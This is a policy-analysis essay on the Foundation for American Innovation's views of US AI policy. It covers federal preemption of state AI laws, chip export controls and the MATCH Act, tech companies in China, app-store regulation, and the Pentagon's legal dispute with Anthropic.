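That is close to Ball's position. Ball has argued that the Justice Department should challenge the state AI laws that most clearly violate the Constitution, starting with Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which he sees as importing the European Union's AI rules. Cochrane and Ball agree that one state shouldn't set national policy. They disagree with the moratorium's supporters mainly about how many laws to override to prevent that.

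LawAI, a legal research institute, made the related objection that the moratorium was too broad, since it covered laws regulating AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems in general. Supporters could point to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which shows that Congress can stop states from regulating something without regulating it itself. The act barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while cutting federal rules in the same areas. But it covered only those few matters, and an aviation law as broad as the moratorium would have kept states from regulating airplanes at all.

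The moratorium exempted "generally applicable" laws, which gave its supporters a partial reply. A state could still have prosecuted someone who used AI to commit fraud, for example. But the exemption would not have helped where AI creates a problem that older laws don't cover, which is often why legislators write a new law.

Republicans soon tried again to block the enforcement of state AI laws. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new language by November 2025. That month, President Trump called for a single federal standard, and in December he signed an order seeking a "minimally burdensome" one. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) concluded that preemption would still require a bipartisan compromise in Congress.

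Ball's "Be It Enacted" proposes a federal AI statute that would override some state laws. Hammond and Dillingham wanted a national standard too, but they did not support every bill that promised one. In early 2026 Hammond wrote that the White House's new legislative framework represented "real progress". A few months later he and Dillingham attacked a rival proposal in "The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster".

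Safety advocates objected to the White House framework. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argued in *The Federal AI Policy Framework* that it overrode state laws "in the most important places" and replaced them with almost nothing. He liked that it protected free speech from the federal government, but he could not support even a strong version of it because it mentioned catastrophic risks only as a national security concern.

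The next proposal did more to meet that criticism. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who later joined the bill to rebuild Congress's technology office, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, states could not pass or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the 269-page draft called for twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The draft also sought $100 million for CAISI.

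Compared with the moratorium, the draft would block fewer state laws for less than a third as long, and it would impose federal duties on developers in exchange. It seems to leave states free to regulate how people use AI, for instance in hiring. But the line between regulating use and regulating development could be hard to draw. If a state requires chatbots to protect children, a developer may have to train its model differently, and a court would have to decide whether the law "targets" development.

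House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. ARI's *Our Priorities* opposes preemption until strong federal safeguards exist, a condition many safety advocates share. The draft's supporters can answer that regular audits are a real safeguard, and that states would regain their powers after three years if Congress did nothing more. But AI can change a great deal in three years, so the audits would have to work almost from the start. Congress would also have to judge how well they worked, and Graves has complained that Congress lacks its own technical staff.

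No version had become law by early December 2026. On July 23, House members introduced the audit and transparency provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026) covered in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In September, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but unlikely to do it quickly. After Democratic gains in the November midterms, Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that she expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard was possible. The FRONTIER Act, too, will lapse if it doesn't pass by early January.

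### How much of this did FAI cause?

In letters to supporters, Graves often says that a government action "reflects" or "follows" a colleague's argument. He went further at the end of 2025, writing in the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) letter that FAI's scholars had "helped shape federal law, executive orders, and state legislation". A match between a proposal and a policy is weak evidence of that influence, because officials may have reached the same view independently or heard it first from a company or another think tank.

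The AI Action Plan is the strongest evidence of FAI's influence, because Ball wrote much of it. But he was working for the government at the time and became an FAI senior fellow only the month after its release. His role shows that one of FAI's closest associates shaped the plan, not that FAI's recommendations did. Personal ties, such as Michael Kratsios's past seat on FAI's board, make influence more plausible. The overlap between the plan and FAI's recommendations adds little evidence, because many groups wanted faster permits and tighter chip controls.

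Graves's claims about 2026 vary in strength. The Foundation for American Innovation's second-quarter letter says that CAISI's new testing agreements did what Ball had urged. But OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024, so CAISI was extending an existing program. The letter also links Ball's argument about Colorado to the Justice Department's decision to join a lawsuit against the state's AI law. But xAI had brought the suit, and Trump had already opposed separate state rules, which could also explain the department's decision.

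In the letter, Graves describes the draft Great American AI Act as "structured like" Ball's "Be It Enacted". Two long bills are less likely to share a structure by chance than to share a goal, but the resemblance can't show whether the drafters used Ball's text or worked from a common source.

The most concrete claim is Graves's report that King, an FAI staff member, gave technical assistance on a smaller bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill targets unauthorized distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later voted unanimously to advance the bill. The description of King's work is FAI's own account, but an outsider could check it with the bill's sponsors.

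## When do they want the government to restrain technology companies and trade with China?

Graves's colleagues want the government to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China. They are more cautious about regulating app stores and other large platforms, and they object when officials punish an American AI company for refusing the government's terms. Graves himself wrote about that last issue in a post on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Samuel Hammond, Dean Ball, Luke Hogg and others at FAI produced the work on chips and platforms.

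### Chips and the machines that make them

Frontier AI runs on huge numbers of specialized chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict sales to China of both the finished chips and the machines that print and etch circuits onto silicon. The controls cover the machines because a country with good enough ones could eventually make its own chips.

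Hammond defended the chip rules in *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing*, published in The American Conservative in November 2025. President Trump had just said that no other country would get Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell line. Hammond expected that within a year the chips then used for chatbots would run "armies of autonomous AI engineers and scientists," so a country's share of the world's computing power would increasingly determine its economic and military strength. He wrote that China was adding energy supply faster than the United States and could leap ahead if it also had the chips.

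He also explained how a buyer could get around a per-chip limit. Nvidia's B30A, a model tailored to China, is half of its best chip at half the price, so a Chinese company could buy two. Hammond backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would give American customers the first chance to buy chips bound for China whenever supplies were short.

Much of the essay is about Nvidia's lobbying. Hammond says that after he wrote about chip smuggling, the company's representatives asked to meet him and insisted that not a single chip had been diverted, although restricted chips were openly for sale on Chinese websites. He objects that Nvidia had become powerful enough to shift national policy in its shareholders' favor, though he doesn't blame a global company for wanting global sales.

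In *Export Control Loopholes*, his testimony to a House subcommittee later that month, Ball (2025) focused on the machines and wanted the controls tightened. He told members that the United States was getting "the worst of both worlds", with high costs to its own companies and little effect on China. In his summary in the Foundation for American Innovation's year-end letter, Graves mentions "reforms" without saying whether they would tighten or loosen the controls.

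Ball's evidence was mostly about gaps between American rules and those of allies. In 2019 Trump persuaded the Dutch government to block sales to China of the most advanced chip-printing machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. But the Netherlands still let some Chinese firms buy certain older ASML machines for making ordinary chips. Ball said the buyers stockpile these machines or move them to advanced production lines, and that every AI chip Huawei makes depends on them. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA mostly can't sell to Chinese chipmakers, but Tokyo Electron of Japan can sell them tools that do the same job. Foreign competitors' sales in China jumped after the American rules took effect. Many components are also not restricted, so Chinese companies can try to build the machines themselves.

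Ball proposed to start with diplomacy. If allies did not soon match the American rules, he wanted Washington to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets it restrict foreign-made goods that contain American technology or are made directly with it. He also questioned whether the allies should help China gain a foothold in the cheap, older chips used in cars and appliances. China had recently used its control of rare earths as leverage, and it could do the same with these chips. He left that decision to Congress.

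Hammond and Daniel King, an FAI research fellow, reached much the same conclusion five months later in FAI's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026). They supported a bipartisan bill that would set a timetable for Ball's two steps. The Commerce and State Departments would have 150 days to get allies to adopt equivalent controls, with a possible 90-day extension if talks were making real progress. After that, Commerce would have to apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The bill would also ban sales of the key machines to all of China, whereas existing rules often name particular companies, which can buy through front companies. And it would stop suppliers from servicing machines already installed at five Chinese chip companies, including Huawei, because such precise equipment soon needs expert maintenance.

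King and Hammond credit the chip controls with helping to raise America's share of the world's AI computing power to about 75 percent, against China's 15 percent. American companies have also invested heavily in data centers, so the controls probably explain only part of that gap. King and Hammond estimate that Huawei's planned production of one leading chip in 2026 equals less than 1 percent of American-designed output, after adjusting for quality. A skeptic could conclude from this that the present rules work well enough, but King and Hammond focus on how quickly Chinese firms are improving, and want to act before those firms learn to catch up using the machines already in China.

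Ball and Hammond agree on chipmaking machines but may differ over finished chips. Ball told the subcommittee that chip controls could make Nvidia and AMD lose the worldwide community of developers who build on their products, which he sees as a basis of their lead. Hammond gives that risk little weight. But Ball said he was not addressing whether the chip controls were wise, so his testimony shows only a reservation about them.

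Critics have attacked the MATCH Act on several grounds. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) blames "special interest lobbying" for Congress's enthusiasm, and cites a Reuters report that Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, was a driving force behind the bill. Micron would benefit because the bill's targets include CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. A company's self-interest doesn't make a policy wrong. But Hammond's essay treats Nvidia's lobbying as a reason to distrust Nvidia's arguments, and the same suspicion should apply to Micron.

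Allies have a stronger complaint. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) reported that they are frustrated that Washington wants their companies to give up large revenues in China while American firms may still sell some advanced AI chips there. That weakens the diplomatic step that both Ball and the bill rely on. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* adds that putting the rules into statute would make them almost impossible to change. That is largely why Hammond wants them in statute, since a president could no longer trade them away. But it would also be harder to correct a control that turned out to hurt American firms more than Chinese ones.

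By August 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved three bills: the MATCH Act (36–8), the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write existing limits on the most advanced chips into law (42–2), and a bill requiring technology that verifies where chips are (42–0). Hammond then joined American Compass and Heritage Action, two conservative groups, in a letter asking House leaders to put all three into the annual defense bill. The letter, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), cites reports that the Chinese developer of the Kimi K3 model trained it on restricted Blackwell chips, at least partly inside China. If those reports are right, a ban on sales needs much better enforcement, and the claim that controls have held China back is weaker than it seemed.

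Graves has left the details of chip policy to these colleagues. In his letters, he reports their work but doesn't give his own view on which chips or machines to restrict. In his 2023 statement on FAI's new name, he opposed digital authoritarianism, which is consistent with controls on China, but he didn't say how strict they should be.

### American companies in China, and customers elsewhere

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Web of Dependencies* (2025), a report by Hogg, examines what eleven American companies do inside China: Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Google, HP, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Qualcomm. Hogg used public sources and worked down the layers of the industry, from online platforms through operating systems and cloud services to hardware. He then gave each company a scorecard.

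Hogg found that several companies had complied with Chinese censorship and surveillance demands, and that some had helped develop the tools. Others had passed advanced technology to organizations linked to China's military or security services through research partnerships, investments or shared intellectual property. Some still bought from suppliers implicated in forced labor. He also wrote that, to keep operating in China, companies have sometimes let officials inspect their code or have weakened their encryption, which can expose Americans to hackers.

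Hogg measures the companies against American strategy and human rights policy, so a company can obey the law and still do badly. This suits his purpose, which is to encourage congressional oversight and a rethink of policy, not to prosecute anyone. The report is a history, so a poor record may also reflect deals that a company has since ended. Hogg's main explanation is that the more a company depends on Chinese customers and factories, the harder it is for the company to refuse Beijing, and that better managers alone won't change this.

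The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, takes the opposite view in *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026). A company that left would lose revenue that could pay for research, and Chinese competitors might take over its customers. These are good reasons to sell ordinary products in China, but they do little to justify helping with surveillance. Hogg's evidence would be most useful if Congress wanted to treat the two differently.

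The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), a plan for selling American AI abroad, recommends that the government concentrate on treaty allies and on "swing states" in the Global South that might otherwise buy from China. The "stack" is the full set of products, from chips to models and applications. Graves's letter for early 2026 lists four authors, all from outside the foundation: Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, Sarosh Nagar of University College London and Liam Patell of the research group GovAI.

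They don't expect the market to do this alone. Companies tend to pursue the most profitable customers instead of the most strategic ones, and many buyers lack money or can't judge what AI would be worth to them. They want officials to organize exporters into groups, help with financing, and use diplomacy to create demand and calm worries about dependence on the United States. Calming those worries could be difficult, because the MATCH Act would threaten toolmakers in the Netherlands and Japan, both American allies, with American restrictions just as Washington asked the two countries to rely on American technology.

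### App stores and large platforms

Hogg and Josh Levine, FAI's director of technology and statecraft, describe competition in smartphones as a "mobile trilemma." According to the summary of their paper in FAI's mid-2026 letter, people want privacy, security and integration from a phone, but a gain in one often limits the others. For example, if a law made Apple open its messaging system to a competitor's smartwatch, the watch would work better with the phone and compete more fairly with Apple's own, but another company could read some private messages. Levine and Hogg want lawmakers to consider these trade-offs before choosing a rule.

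Research fellow Sophia Bulla applies similar reasoning to the European Union's two main platform laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. She argues that they are meant to make companies provide all the benefits of their technology with none of the drawbacks. But she thinks regulation can still improve large platforms and make it easier for competitors to challenge them if lawmakers acknowledge the trade-offs.

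Other FAI writers are more combative. In late 2025, the foundation published an article headlined "Congress Can Hold App Stores Accountable". In another, Hogg and Evan Swarztrauber, a non-resident senior fellow, asked why taxpayers were funding Big Tech contracts "with nothing to show for it". Hogg has also taken part in debates on middleware, software from outside companies that would let people choose how a social network filters what they see. Middleware is meant to weaken a platform's control over its users without having the government decide what they read.

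Graves reports this work in his letters without giving his own view of app stores, antitrust or Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It is therefore unclear from the letters whether his thinking has changed since he ran R Street's technology department. He may not share either Hogg's hostility to Big Tech contracts or R Street's preference for free markets on every such question.

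Defenders of the large companies say that their size pays for innovation. ITIF's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025) reports that Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $227 billion on research and development in 2024, more than the federal government's budget for non-defense research. A law that broke up these companies could put some of that spending at risk. The total is much less relevant to a narrower rule, such as one on how app stores treat competing apps, because a company can do valuable research and still use its store to keep rivals out. The trilemma is more useful here because it focuses on what phone users would give up under a particular rule.

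### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, barred the military from using its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until the end of February 27 to agree. If it refused, officials threatened either to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law for directing private industry, to force Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, or to declare the company a "supply-chain risk". That declaration would require other government contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their operations.

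Graves and Max Bodach opposed both penalties in a post that the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) published on the day of the deadline. Most of the post collects comments by Ball and Hammond. But in the conclusion, Graves and Bodach warn that either penalty would threaten American leadership in frontier AI, and they "urge the Department of War and Anthropic" to find a way to avoid that. This comes close to taking a position, which FAI generally does not do. Anthropic also helps fund FAI.

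Ball and Hammond called the two threats contradictory, because using the Defense Production Act would treat Claude as too important for the military to lose, while the supply-chain label would treat Anthropic as a danger to expel. Ball added that the Pentagon had freely signed the contract it now wanted to escape, and that it had no replacement ready, because Claude was the only frontier model on its classified networks. He said that forcing Anthropic to remove the limits would amount to "quasi-nationalization", and that the supply-chain label could scare off the investors who pay for new models. Hammond thought that Anthropic didn't trust the Pentagon to use Claude appropriately every time, and that the Pentagon didn't trust Anthropic to let it use Claude whenever it needed to.

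A product can be vital even if its supplier is unreliable, and an army that depends on one company has good reason to worry about that company's refusals, which weakens the charge of contradiction. Ball's point that the Pentagon had no replacement is a stronger objection, because the label would have cut the Pentagon off from a tool it was still using. The Pentagon chose the label but still required Anthropic to provide Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from subcontracting to the company.

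Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Within days, FAI filed a supporting brief in the case before the federal appeals court in Washington, along with Ball, the Institute for Progress and several others. In *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), FAI general counsel Tim Hwang and research fellow Sam Roland argued that Congress defined supply-chain risk in technical terms and set steps that officials must follow before excluding a supplier. Officials must give the company notice and a chance to respond, find that no less intrusive measure would work, put their findings in writing and notify Congress. Hwang and Roland said the record did not show that the Pentagon had done all this. They did not address whether the Pentagon had acted wisely, and they asked the court to preserve the Pentagon's lawful power to exclude risky suppliers.

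The right split over the case. The libertarian Cato Institute backed Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* supported the Pentagon. The institute's chief legal officer, Leigh Ann O'Neill, said that Anthropic wanted to be the future of American power "right up until American power asks something of it". She has a serious argument that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the military fights, and that a contractor shouldn't be able to veto a lawful operation. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. The supply-chain label went further, because it also affected the company's business with other contractors.

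The appeals court has so far sided with the government. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing military technology during an active conflict. On September 25 it rejected Anthropic's challenge, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Secretary of War "did not transgress any limits on his authority". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over what counts as a supply-chain risk under the law. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and that request was still pending in mid-November.

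Anthropic has done better in California, where it challenged the government's actions under a different law. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes the tension between the Washington court's refusal of a stay in April and the preliminary injunction the California court had already granted. By June Anthropic was asking the California judge for a final ruling without a trial, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026).

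The government soon put pressure on the company in another way. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1.

On June 29, while the models were still unavailable, FAI announced a legal team to fight "the concentration of power, incumbent rent-seeking, and government overreach in AI". Incumbent rent-seeking here means established companies using rules to protect their profits. The Foundation for American Innovation's *FAI Launches Frontier Legal Defense Program* (2026) cites battles over government control and the autonomy of AI labs but doesn't mention the June order, so it is unclear whether the order prompted the project. Hwang, formerly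 Google's first global policy lead for AI, runs the program.

FAI's staff also worry that the government could pressure companies through ordinary purchasing. Ball objected to contract terms that the General Services Administration proposed for agencies buying AI, and a group including Levine, Hammond and Hwang objected separately. The group argued that the clause tried to solve too many problems at once, regardless of what an agency used AI for or how risky that use was.

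### Is there one principle?

Hwang's brief and Hammond's wish to put chip controls into law both fit one possible principle, that the government may restrain companies if it follows rules set by Congress. But an appeals court has now held that the Pentagon did stay within the law, and the principle doesn't explain why Graves and Bodach objected. They did so before there was any designation to review, because they thought the penalties would damage America's lead in AI.

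The goal of keeping that lead explains more. It can justify both stopping Nvidia from selling its best chips to China and leaving Anthropic strong enough to attract investors. It explains little about app stores, where Levine and Hogg are mainly concerned with competition and phone owners' interests. It also doesn't settle the Anthropic case, because the America First Policy Institute also wants American power to grow but thinks the Pentagon should have won.

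It is harder to settle who should decide what the national interest requires when a company and the government disagree. Hammond would overrule Nvidia because its sales could strengthen a rival military, but he called forcing Anthropic to drop its limits soft nationalization. The cases differ because an export ban stops a company from selling something to an adversary, while the Pentagon's first threat would have forced a company to make something it had refused to make. The June order blurs that distinction because the government used export controls, which Hammond wants to strengthen, to take an American company's models off the market.
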